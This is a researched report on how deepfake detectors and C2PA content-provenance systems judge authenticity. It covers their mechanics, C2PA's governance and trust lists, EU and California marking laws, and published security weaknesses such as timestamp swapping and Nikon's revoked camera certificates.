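# Deepfake detectors and content-provenance services as judges of what is authentic

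## How a file comes to be called authentic

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it passes for a record of a real person or event. Banks, social media platforms, newsrooms and courts consult two kinds of tools when they decide whether to treat a file as genuine. This report calls any tool used in this way an "authenticity service". A detector is a trained classifier that scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated or manipulated. A provenance system attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed since. The main provenance system follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body.

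The Hong Kong police learned of the best-known deepfake fraud in late January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, had joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He put aside his suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). The official account describes simpler methods than most retellings do. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, the fraud began with an ordinary phishing email. The police believed that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the executive, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent their remaining instructions by instant message.

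The same reply describes a smaller case that matters more to banks. A syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, and took about HK$200,000 before the police arrested nine people. Fraud like this gives lenders that check applicants by camera a reason to want a detector.

It is hard to establish how much deepfake fraud takes place. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the center that year. This total is a poor measure of deepfakes. It covers every use of AI, including chatbots that write phishing emails. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and "distress" scams, in which a criminal clones the voice of a relative in trouble, account for a little over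 $5 million. The FBI also thinks that many victims never notice the AI, in which case the real total is higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* points out that this was the first AI section in the report's 25 years, so the figures don't show a trend. Even so, losses of $893 million are enough to make a fraud department look for tools. Platforms and newsrooms have the same trouble with footage of wars and elections, where a wrong call damages their credibility.

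### Unchanged, from where, and true?

People who ask whether a file is authentic may be asking whether anyone has changed it since some earlier moment, where it came from, or whether what it shows is true.

The answers often differ. The video that fooled the Arup employee may well have reached him exactly as the fraudsters made it, in which case a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong. If someone posts an unaltered photograph of a 2019 flood and says it shows today's flood, the post is false even though the photograph came from a real camera. A newspaper photo that the picture desk has cropped and brightened has changed since capture, but it isn't dishonest.

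The makers of provenance systems say openly which of these questions their systems don't answer. In a paper answering common objections, C2PA (2025) writes that its records make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". They show that the data is intact and that a recognised party signed it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), by a Microsoft team that includes some of the technology's pioneers, likewise says that how far anyone should believe the content depends on how far they trust the signer.

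### The signature route

Take a photojournalist who photographs a collapsed bridge with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. Leica, Nikon and Canon all sell such cameras.

The camera first runs the image data through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a number of fixed length. C2PA uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number. The same image always gives the same number. If one pixel changes, about half the bits flip, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second image with the same hash. The hash can therefore stand in for the exact image.

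Next the camera writes a manifest, a bundle of statements that travels with the photo. C2PA publicly calls these records Content Credentials. A manifest has three parts: assertions, a claim and a claim signature. The assertions are the statements themselves, such as the time of capture. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and requires two of them in every manifest: a list of actions ("created", "edited", "published") and a "hard binding", which holds the hash and so ties the manifest to this image only. The claim gathers the assertions together, and the claim signature is a digital signature that covers both.

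The camera creates the signature with a private key stored inside it. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certification authority issues a signing certificate that ties the public key to a named product once the product has passed C2PA's evaluation. The camera can sign a photo at a collapsed bridge without an internet connection, but it needs one to fetch a trusted timestamp. The newspaper can add the timestamp later, as long as it does so before the certificate expires. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid on that date.

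An editor at the paper then crops the photo. The crop breaks the hard binding, so the editing software writes a new manifest with a new hash, lists the original as a "parent ingredient", and records whether the original's manifest passed its checks at the time. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a reader who has only the cropped version cannot fully verify the original. Readers can see that an earlier check took place, but they have to trust whoever signed the crop for anything they can't verify themselves.

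When a reader or a platform opens the published photo, a validator (the checking software) does roughly this:

1. It recomputes the hash of the image and compares the result with the one in the manifest.
2. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. It follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on the trust list, the list of certification authorities that the validator accepts.
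4. It checks the timestamp, and whether the authority had revoked (cancelled) the certificate by then.

If all of that succeeds, the reader learns that the file has not changed since the newspaper's software signed it, and that the software held a recognised certificate. This establishes the file's integrity and much of its origin, but not all of it, because the core standard does not attribute content to people or organisations, for privacy reasons. Some groups are developing extensions that do. A C2PA record without such an extension identifies a camera or an editing program. Reporters still have to establish whether the bridge fell down that day.

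A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. Any change to the file breaks the hash, so a messaging app that recompresses a photo causes the same failure as a forger who alters it. A photo may lack a manifest because it came from an older camera or because a website removed the manifest. Young and colleagues worry especially about missing manifests, because readers who get used to signed photos may start to dismiss genuine ones that lack a signature.

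### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or text itself. In an image, an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and a matching decoder later reads the signal. The signal is usually a short ID that points to a record stored elsewhere, so if a website removes the manifest, the ID can lead back to a copy. A "robust" watermark survives some editing, while a "fragile" one breaks after a mild change and so shows that the file was altered. Companies that run image generators can also watermark everything their models produce. Finding such a watermark suggests that the picture came from that model, but failing to find one means very little, because cameras and many generators don't add them. Reading a watermark is also more error-prone than comparing two hashes, and an attacker can sometimes remove the signal or copy it onto another picture.

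Software computes a fingerprint from the picture, without adding anything to the file, and looks for a match in a database of pictures it has processed before. The fingerprint is a "soft" hash. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a good soft hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. One simple version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. That gives 64 bits, and two pictures count as a match if only a few bits differ. Two unrelated pictures can therefore have similar hashes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches. They think fingerprints are useful to investigators working by hand but unsuitable as a basis for high-confidence results shown to the public.

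### The detector route

Now suppose the bridge photo reaches a platform as a screenshot, with no manifest, no watermark and no match in any database. The platform has only the pixels to examine, so it sends them to a detector.

The detector's developers labelled a large number of images as camera-made or AI-generated, then trained a neural network until its output separated the two groups reasonably well. The network may rely on faint regularities in noise or texture, but often nobody, including the developers, can say which ones. Given a new image, the network returns a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the image more closely resembles the AI-generated images used in training.

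To turn a detector's score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a file synthetic. If the bridge photo scores 0.62, the detector calls it synthetic with a threshold of 0.5 and genuine with a threshold of 0.7. The choice depends on which mistake the customer would rather make, because a lower threshold produces more false positives (genuine files called synthetic) and a higher one more false negatives (synthetic files called genuine). A bank may set the threshold low because it can ask a suspicious applicant to come into a branch, while a news agency may want it high to avoid rejecting a true picture of a war crime. Someone who sees only the word "synthetic" on a screen cannot tell that anyone made this policy choice.

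The chance that a file is fake depends on how common fakes are among the files being checked as well as on the detector's score, so a score of 0.9 usually doesn't mean a 90% chance. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of synthetic files and wrongly flag 5% of genuine ones. Among 10,000 files of which 200 are synthetic, it would flag 180 fakes and 490 genuine files, so only about 27% of the flagged files would be fake. If half of the 10,000 were synthetic, that figure would be about 95% with the same detector and threshold. The share of fakes is very different in a bank's queue of suspicious loan applications and in a newspaper's photo archive.

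Of the three questions, the detector addresses only origin, which it judges by what the file resembles. It has no earlier version of the file to compare and no signature to trace. It also gives a yes or no answer, though neither fits a growing share of material. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of captured and generated parts, and it isn't clear what the right verdict would be on an image of a real bridge under a generated sky.

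Human experts face a similar limit, because failing to find signs of forgery does not prove that a file is genuine, however long they look. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, stabilised the footage, studied the shadows, did calculations on the sound, measured the scale and traced the scene to a street in the town of Minab. After at least 100 viewings and talks with other specialists, he had found no conclusive evidence of fakery. He still could not bring himself to declare the video authentic, according to Infobae's *El forense digital Hany Farid reconoce que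 ya no confía en sus* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report.

This leaves room for the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The liar doesn't need to make a deepfake, as long as everyone knows deepfakes exist and no expert will swear that the video is genuine. An authenticity service can reduce this advantage by letting a newspaper show a signature that goes back to the camera. But it can also increase the advantage if it wrongly flags a genuine video as fake, because the liar can then cite a technical verdict.

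### Who can repeat the check

The two routes differ in how far outsiders can check the result, which matters a great deal for the power of whoever runs them. C2PA publishes its specification free of charge, and its trust list is public. Anyone with the signed file and that list can run the validator's steps on their own computer and should get the same answer as the platform did. If two validators disagree, for instance because one still accepts an older trust list, an outsider can find the reason. Repeating the check shows that the signature is valid, but not that the certification authority was right to issue the certificate or that the key was still held by someone honest.

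Outsiders usually cannot check a proprietary detector's verdict. A photographer whose picture is labeled "synthetic" may be able to submit it again, if the vendor sells access, and may get the same score, but a second score from the same detector is not independent confirmation. The photographer cannot inspect the network or the training images, and often cannot find out what threshold was used or whether the vendor has recently changed the model.

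Watermark decoders also tend to be closed, for a defensible reason. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker with free access to a decoder can use it as an "oracle", altering a picture repeatedly until the decoder no longer detects the watermark. They want extra safeguards before anyone opens such a decoder to the public. A vendor can fairly make the same argument for keeping a detector closed, but the photographer still has to take the verdict on trust.

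A deepfake detector or provenance service affects a payment or a post only when a person acts on its output or writes a rule that does so automatically. It is therefore a gatekeeper only to the extent that other people rely on it. The Hong Kong police advise people to verify with a phone call when a relative or friend asks for money by video. If a finance department always makes such a call before paying, its detector has very little power, whatever the score. The same detector has much more power on a platform that deletes every upload scoring above 0.8, with no human review or appeal.

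## What the standards and laws show about who decides

Anyone can write software that signs photographs to the C2PA standard, without joining the organisation. But for other people's validators to accept the signature, the software needs a certificate from an authority on the trust list. C2PA decides which authorities go on that list and which products they may serve, and its program rules, charter and membership agreement are therefore evidence of who holds formal power over signed media. Laws in the European Union and California give a different kind of power to companies whose models generate media, by requiring them to mark that media and supply tools that look for the marks.

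### How a product earns the right to sign

Suppose a small company has built a camera app for human-rights monitors and wants a newspaper's validator to accept the app's photos. It has to apply to the C2PA Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that publishes free software for the standard, lists the steps in *C2PA conformance program*. The company fills in an expression-of-interest form, signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the program's staff.

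Much of the evidence concerns the app's private signing key, because anyone who copies it can sign a forgery that appears to come from the app. The company fills in a set template explaining how the app creates and stores its keys, which outside systems it relies on, and what protects it against misconfiguration and abuse.

C2PA then gives the product an assurance level, which grades how confident others can be that its signatures reflect what the product is supposed to do. There are currently two levels. Level 2 requires keys held in secure hardware, and live evidence from the device or server when it requests a certificate. C2PA sets a maximum level for the product, but an individual copy can get a lower one. For example, the same app might get Level 2 on a newer phone but Level 1 on a phone without a suitable security chip. The certification authority writes the level into the certificate,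 where a validator can read it.

A successful applicant gets a place on the public list of conforming products and a conformance letter, which it takes to a certification authority. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describes the process at SSL.com, one of the listed authorities. Before issuing a certificate, SSL.com checks that the company is a registered business that really operates, that its contact details are genuine, and that the certificate is for the product C2PA approved. Each authority sets its own prices.

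At launch, C2PA's conformance program relied on applicants to declare that they met its requirements, although C2PA calls this process an evaluation. Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the program, explained this "self-assertion" in a talk in May 2025. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) is a summary of that talk, generated by Google's NotebookLM and verified by Perry. C2PA started with self-assertion because auditing was complex and it wanted to launch quickly. Perry acknowledged that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". He described plans for independent checks, software to test products, and two further assurance levels.

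Independent checks seem to have been slow to arrive. In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* still described C2PA certification as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's functions or source code, so a listed product may not follow the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares the program to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification, but this overstates the program's rigor, since Wi-Fi certification uses test laboratories. Someone does read the C2PA application and can ask difficult questions, and the company signs a contract that it could later be in breach of. But an applicant that lied about where it kept its keys might well be certified.

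### Who can say no

According to Perry, the C2PA steering committee governs the program and the Conformance Task Force administers it. Between them, they can reject the camera app. A certification authority can also refuse, for instance if it can't confirm that the company exists. If C2PA refuses, the company can't turn to a more lenient authority, because listed authorities may issue production certificates only to conforming products.

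If C2PA took the camera app off the list, SSL.com could not renew the app's free certificate, which lasts a year. The app would lose the ability to make acceptable signatures within that year, even if nobody revoked its certificate. Removing a certification authority would do much more damage, because every product that depended on it would need a certificate from another authority, including products with no problems of their own. Browser makers have used this kind of power over the authorities that issue website certificates.

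Applicants have some recourse, as Perry's talk mentions mediation and dispute resolution in the legal agreements they sign. However, C2PA's program page and FAQs name no outside body that would hear a rejected company's complaint. The agreements cover only certification authorities, companies that make signing products, and companies that make validators, not photographers. If C2PA and a camera manufacturer have a dispute, a photographer's new pictures may stop passing validation, and the photographer has no contract under which to object.

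The people who run the program also work for companies that need its approval. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* lists employees of the chip designer Arm and of Google among the task force's three co-chairs. It also reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest assurance level. This doesn't show favouritism, since Google had the money and hardware to reach that level early, and people who know how secure phones work tend to be employed by companies that make them. But a competitor that received a lower level would have reason to ask who had read its application, and to object if it was a rival's employee.

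### The committee behind the list

C2PA's *Membership* page lists 11 steering committee members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok, and Truepic, a company that sells image verification. The committee has changed since Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA's *News* page, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the committee in 2024. C2PA (2026) announced TikTok's promotion to the committee in July 2026. Arm is now a "general" member, and Intel is a "contributor", the lowest tier. X, which sat on the committee when it was Twitter, is also a contributor.

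The BBC is the only news organisation with a steering seat, and no civil-society group has one. WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human-rights abuses, is one of 37 general members, along with the Associated Press, Canon, Nikon and Leica. Agence France-Presse, the New York Times and the non-profit Partnership on AI are contributors.

A member's tier determines what it can vote on in C2PA. The voting rules are in a membership agreement from the Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation affiliate that provides C2PA's legal structure. In an older version of the agreement, each steering member has one seat and one vote on the steering committee. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the members who have attended at least half of its last four meetings. General members can vote on drafts in working groups, but the steering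 committee must approve the finished specification. Contributors can join working groups that the committee opens to them, but they have no vote when consensus fails.

A contested decision needs nine votes from the 11 eligible members, so any three members can block it. At least six of the 11 (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) offer AI image generators. Those six could block any proposal they all disliked, such as a costly new duty on companies that generate media, but they would need three other members to pass one. WITNESS can argue in a working group and vote on the draft, but it cannot block or pass anything at the final stage.

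Under the older agreement, steering members pay $27,000 a year, general members pay $5,000 and contributors pay nothing. Steering and general members must also belong to the Linux Foundation. A large charity could afford a steering seat, but an introductory slide deck from C2PA (2025) describes steering membership as "by invitation", so the charity would also need the existing members to invite it.

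The same agreement restricts what the less powerful members can do when they lose an argument. They may not publish information from C2PA's internal work without approval from the steering committee or the working group. Anyone appealing a committee decision writes to the chairperson, who considers the appeal with the committee that made the decision. A newer agreement, the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), appears to narrow this further. It raises the steering fee to $35,000 and lets only steering members appeal, and only over procedural errors from the previous 30 days. The copy in circulation is on an unofficial website, so these changes need confirmation. If they are right, a general member such as WITNESS has no formal way to appeal.

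There is a decent case for a committee of this kind, because a provenance standard needs cameras to write the records and platforms to keep them. Companies might not have used a specification drawn up by charities and academics in any product. The committee's members also compete with one another, and Sony and the BBC have good commercial reasons to want genuine footage to stand out from generated footage. The charter includes a promise of "openness, balance" and impartial consideration of objections. But only companies and one broadcaster have final votes, so the people who appear in footage or film it at some risk have to rely on those members to consider their interests.

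### What the freeze did to older signers

C2PA has already retired one trust list, which is the best available example of it using its power. Its 2.0 specification established an official list in January 2024, but for well over a year the list in use was an interim one that C2PA (2025), in a white paper on Content Credentials, called "internally maintained & unofficial". C2PA's public Verify website used the interim list to decide which signers to show as known.

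According to its Conformance Program page, C2PA accepted new certificates onto the interim list until 31 December 2025, then froze the list on 1 January 2026, allowing no more additions or updates. Companies already on the list could keep signing with their existing certificates until those expired. After that, they would have to pass the Conformance Program like everyone else. C2PA presented this as a way to encourage companies to move to the newer, more secure version of the standard without forcing them to switch immediately.

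A newspaper with an archive of photos signed under the old arrangements can't be sure how validators will treat them now. C2PA promises that anything signed while a certificate was valid "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model", but this covers only checks against that model. According to C2PA's FAQs, validators may respect the interim list but don't have to, and those that do must distinguish its signatures from those on the official list. So one program might show a photo from 2024 as trusted under older rules, while another reports that it doesn't recognise the signer, and both would be following C2PA's policy.

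In January 2025, an image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its checks. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that the same file, unchanged, failed a year later in both the Verify site and Adobe's inspection tool, and attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. If the image had no trusted timestamp, C2PA's "always" would not have applied to it. An election office that signed its files in good faith could easily have missed that condition.

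New applicants also had to wait. SSL.com announced on 18 February 2026, in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, that it was the first publicly trusted certification authority to issue production certificates under the new rules. This is the company's own claim, and other kinds of authority may have started earlier. If the claim is correct, a small developer that missed the interim list could not get a production certificate from any publicly trusted authority for the first seven weeks of the year.

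### Who the system leaves out or exposes

A reporter with a five-year-old phone and no conforming app cannot sign photos in a way that validators will accept, and may work in a country where a new phone costs several months' pay. Lacking a signature might not matter much while signed photos are rare, but it will start to count against the reporter if readers come to expect one, as Young and colleagues fear they might.

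The developer who wants to help that reporter faces different obstacles. SSL.com offers a free plan with one Level 1 certificate and 10,000 timestamps a year, enough for about 27 photos a day. That is plenty for a small newsroom but very little for a popular app. The business registration checks also suit a company better than three volunteers who maintain a free program. None of these restrictions is unreasonable by itself. Some exclusion is unavoidable, because the signatures would be worthless if an authority issued certificates to anyone who asked.

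The assurance levels could produce a softer form of exclusion. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show provenance from offline devices, including records signed in less secure conditions, but they also want tool makers to explore displays that discourage readers from relying too much on weaker signatures. This is sensible security advice, but it means that the record from a cheap phone may carry a caution that the record from a Pixel 10 doesn't, even when the photographers were equally honest.

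News publishers that want to be recognised by name must also get onto a list of verified publishers kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The certificates of publishers on the list follow the C2PA format. The IPTC wants to limit the number of organisations during the early rollout, so it has set entry requirements that it admits are "potentially restrictive". Publishers with staff who can deal with certificates are presumably best placed to join early, and people seldom doubt that these publishers are authentic.

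For some people, having a provenance record is riskier than not having one. The World Privacy Forum, a US research group, and WITNESS have both warned that these records may reveal who made a piece of media. A record can do this without containing a name, because a manifest can hold the time and place of capture, the device, the software and the list of edits. If a protester films a police beating from a third-floor window, the time and place may be enough for the police to find the flat.

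C2PA's founding charter commits it to specifications that people can use in ways that respect privacy and "personal control of data". Since version 2.0, its trust model has covered products rather than people. Anyone who wants credit can add a separate identity statement, which C2PA's security guidance allows to be pseudonymous or anonymous. The C2PA implementation guidance describes adoption as opt-in. An older version of C2PA's guidance recommends that operators of online manifest repositories let creators redact or remove their records.

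These safeguards hide names well but are less effective at hiding other identifying details. Leaving a person's name out of the certificate, for example, does not remove a location stamp. Redaction works only if the software offers it, the user knows about it and nobody has already copied the record, and C2PA can only recommend it to repository operators. The decision to opt in is often made by someone other than the person at risk. A camera manufacturer decides whether signing is on by default, and an agency can refuse unsigned pictures from freelancers. A protester can still choose not to sign, but the police can then say that the video has no credentials and might be fake.

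### What the law adds

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and can be detected as artificial. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost and the state of the art into account. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

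The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the marking duty. According to recent reports, the duty will apply in full from December 2026.

Article 50 leaves the choice of technology open, but the Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 calls for signed metadata combined with a watermark, and for a detection tool from each provider. It also sets 2 February 2027 as the date for interoperable detection. A C2PA manifest is one obvious form of signed metadata, and the watermark is a backup in case a website strips the metadata. Because the Code is voluntary, a company can try to satisfy Article 50 another way, but it will then have to persuade a regulator that its method is good enough.

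Interoperable detection would help someone with a suspicious picture, who might otherwise have to submit it to one company's tool after another. But if several parties can read every company's watermark, keeping the decoders away from attackers becomes harder. If a single organisation runs a shared reader to limit that risk, it becomes a more important judge of authenticity than any of the separate tools it replaces.

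California takes a similar approach with SB 942, the AI Transparency Act. It covers companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are open to the public in the state. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. They must also offer users the option of a visible label and provide a free public tool that lets anyone upload a file, or link to one, to find out whether the company's own system made or altered it. The law does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a company is in violation counts as a new one.

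AB 853, which California enacted in October 2025, delayed the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and extended them to other businesses. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the files they distribute, show users when reliable data is available, and avoid knowingly removing it. Also from that date, sites that host generative models for download must not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures. From 1 January 2028, manufacturers must build a hidden disclosure into new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state. It must be on by default, but users can turn it off.

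California's legislation makes some effort to protect privacy. It separates data about the system that made a file from data that could identify a person, and it bars companies' public detection tools from displaying the personal data. This keeps strangers from seeing a user's personal data through those tools, but it does not change what the file contains.

AB 853 refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body without naming C2PA, but few organisations fit that description. C2PA's steering committee, which no legislature appointed, could therefore determine what large platforms in California have to read. Google, Meta and TikTok help to approve the standard and also run platforms that would have to recognise it. The law doesn't tell platforms which certification authorities to accept, so even if C2PA's file format becomes a legal requirement, its trust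 list would not.

### Companies that check their own output

Both legal regimes require the company that generated a picture to help the public find out that it did. Google already hides a watermark called SynthID in images from its models, and people can ask its Gemini app whether a picture contains one. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to images from ChatGPT, and in 2024 it gave a group of outside researchers access to a detector for pictures from its DALL-E 3 model. Both companies also help write the C2PA standard as members of its steering committee, and they sign their own output with it.

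This is practical because the company that designed a watermark knows how to read it, and while the decoder has to stay closed, nobody else can read it as well. It is also fair to make the company pay for the tool, since its product created the need for one.

The drawback is clearest when a harmful fake comes from a popular model. Suppose a false video of a candidate taking a bribe spreads before an election, and the company whose model made it would face lawsuits if people found out. Journalists submit the video to the company's tool and find no mark. They can't tell from this whether someone removed the watermark, the tool missed it, or the video came from a different model. The company has an interest in which explanation people believe, and it controls much of the evidence that would show which is correct. California's SB 942 requires companies to collect feedback on how well their tools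 work and use it in any attempt to improve them, but it doesn't require an independent audit of the results. A signed C2PA record is better in this respect because an outsider can check it without asking the company.

The duty to provide a tool is also limited, because each tool required in California only has to cover one company's systems. A fake from a small developer's model, or from software that someone runs at home with the marking code deleted, may pass through every such tool without a match. A user who has tried five of them could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the picture is real.

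All of these texts describe authority on paper, and even C2PA's practice has lagged behind its rules. Conforming validators must refer to the official trust list. Yet after the freeze of January 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page reported that C2PA's Verify site was still using the interim list and would switch "at some point". The program rules alone would therefore have misled a reader about which list decided the results there. They are an even poorer guide to what editors and moderators do. California can make a platform display a provenance record, but nobody can tell from the statute how many people will open the record or whether it will change their minds.

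## What security analyses of provenance show

C2PA's rules determine who may sign a file, and security researchers have studied whether a false record can still pass all the checks. The most thorough study so far is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which a team based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, released in April 2026. It examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the Conformance Program. One author works for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and another, Neal Krawetz, was already a public critic of C2PA. The full study is a preprint.

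The team finds only two security claims in the specification, and argues that a trustworthy provenance system needs three more properties:

- **Claim integrity** (claimed by C2PA): a validator can detect tampering with the manifest.
- **Weak file integrity** (claimed by C2PA): a validator can detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signer has excluded from protection.
- **Timestamp agreement** (added by the team): the camera and the validator have the same timestamp for the signature.
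- **Validator consistency** (added by the team): validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists give the same answer.
- **Strong file integrity** (added by the team): a validator can detect a change to any part of the file.

C2PA has never claimed to stop people from removing a manifest altogether, so the team doesn't count that against it.

The study concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. Security researchers apply a strict standard here, under which a system fails a goal if an attacker with realistic powers can violate it even once, so an ordinary signed photo may still be exactly what its manifest describes.

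### Replacing the date

The study includes a formal analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol as an exact series of messages and assume that nobody can break the cryptography itself. They give an imaginary attacker control over the messages, then use software to search everything the rules allow to happen. The team used CPSA (Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer), which starts from what one party has seen and works out what the others could have done. Here it starts from a validator that has accepted a photo with a certain timestamp. The goal of timestamp agreement holds if the camera must have received the same timestamp in every possible history, but the analysis found that the goal does not hold.

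The camera's signature protects the photo and its manifest, and the trusted timestamp protects the signature. But nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp, so someone can swap the timestamp for another genuine one without failing any check. The team did this to an image, and the public Verify site displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

If the timestamp service is honest, a replacement timestamp can only move the date forward, because the service records the time when it receives a request. A later date would still help someone pass off an old photo of a flood as a new one. The manifest may also contain the camera's record of the capture time, but a reader would have to notice that the two dates disagreed.

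Backdating would be more useful to a forger, since people mainly use timestamps to show that a picture existed before some event. Buchanan (2026) demonstrated backdating in October in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, a post on his programming and security blog. He published an image of the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August 2026 with a valid timestamp from several hours before the draw. The timestamp service had worked properly, but C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file outside the signature's protection, so a genuine timestamp proves nothing about what those parts contain. Version 2.4 of the standard still allows this.

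### Nikon's revoked certificates

When a signing key leaks or a product turns out to be faulty, revoking the certificate works only if software checks whether it has been revoked. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that websites' certificates need this check because certificate users keep local copies. C2PA makes the check optional, so a conforming validator can accept a signature made with a key known to be compromised.

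C2PA's reason is privacy. The one method it permits, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, involves asking the authority about a particular certificate, which can reveal that somebody is looking at a file from that signer. The team thinks C2PA has chosen badly even on privacy grounds, because it forbids validators from downloading the authority's whole list of revoked certificates and looking for the signer there, which would not reveal which file the user had open.

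On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6 III camera with a C2PA signing service that would enable users "to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". About a week later, a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that his Z6 III would sign a picture taken by another camera that had no certificate. The fault was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines an earlier picture with a new one. The camera signed the result without establishing where the earlier picture had come from. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

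Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. Nikon emailed its registered users to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, so photographers lost the credentials on their genuine pictures as well. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, which warned that the credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

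PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (22 September 2025) explains that the pug image kept passing because the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed, as they should have. Cameras that already had certificates could also keep signing images as long as their owners didn't reconnect them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon switched off its own online verification, according to heise online's *Photo news*, but other sites still accepted the false images, and a manufacturer can't force other companies' validators to check for revoked certificates.

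*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* uses an AI image that Horshack's camera signed as an example. Adobe's inspection tool reported the signature as valid, another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and the Adobe result to more than six months later, but the paper came out on 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November, so one of those dates must be wrong. The revocation more likely happened in September, because Nikon sent its email that month and Horshack's forced checks were already failing by 22 September. In either case, Adobe's tool still reported the signature on a known forgery as valid long after the revocation.

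### Unsigned parts, conflicting answers and expiry

The excluded stretches that Buchanan exploited exist so that people can remove private details, such as a location, after taking a photo. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location in one of them. The Maryland team changed the location in a signed Pixel photo, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location and did not detect the change. For a human-rights monitor trying to prove where an attack took place, the location may be the most important part of the record. The team suggests using additional signatures to handle removals.

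The same researchers also tested several widely used validators and found that one could accept an image that another rejected, and that validators gave conflicting results on whether AI had made a picture. The researchers attribute this to missing information (for example, a manifest doesn't give the version of the standard it follows), rules that leave too much to each validator, and a certification process that doesn't examine source code. These conflicts weaken one of the main advantages of provenance over detectors, because repeating a check with a different validator may give a different result. Newspaper readers are likely to accept the result from whichever validator the newspaper has chosen.

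Expiry is another problem. The signed image from Arizona's pilot stopped validating within a year, although an example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes a camera's manifest that "would remain valid indefinitely". US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and the study cites similar periods for some financial records (25 months) and political advertisements (two years). Trusted timestamps make expiry easier to deal with than the other problems, but voters who later checked Arizona's image would see only that it had failed validation.

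### What C2PA has changed

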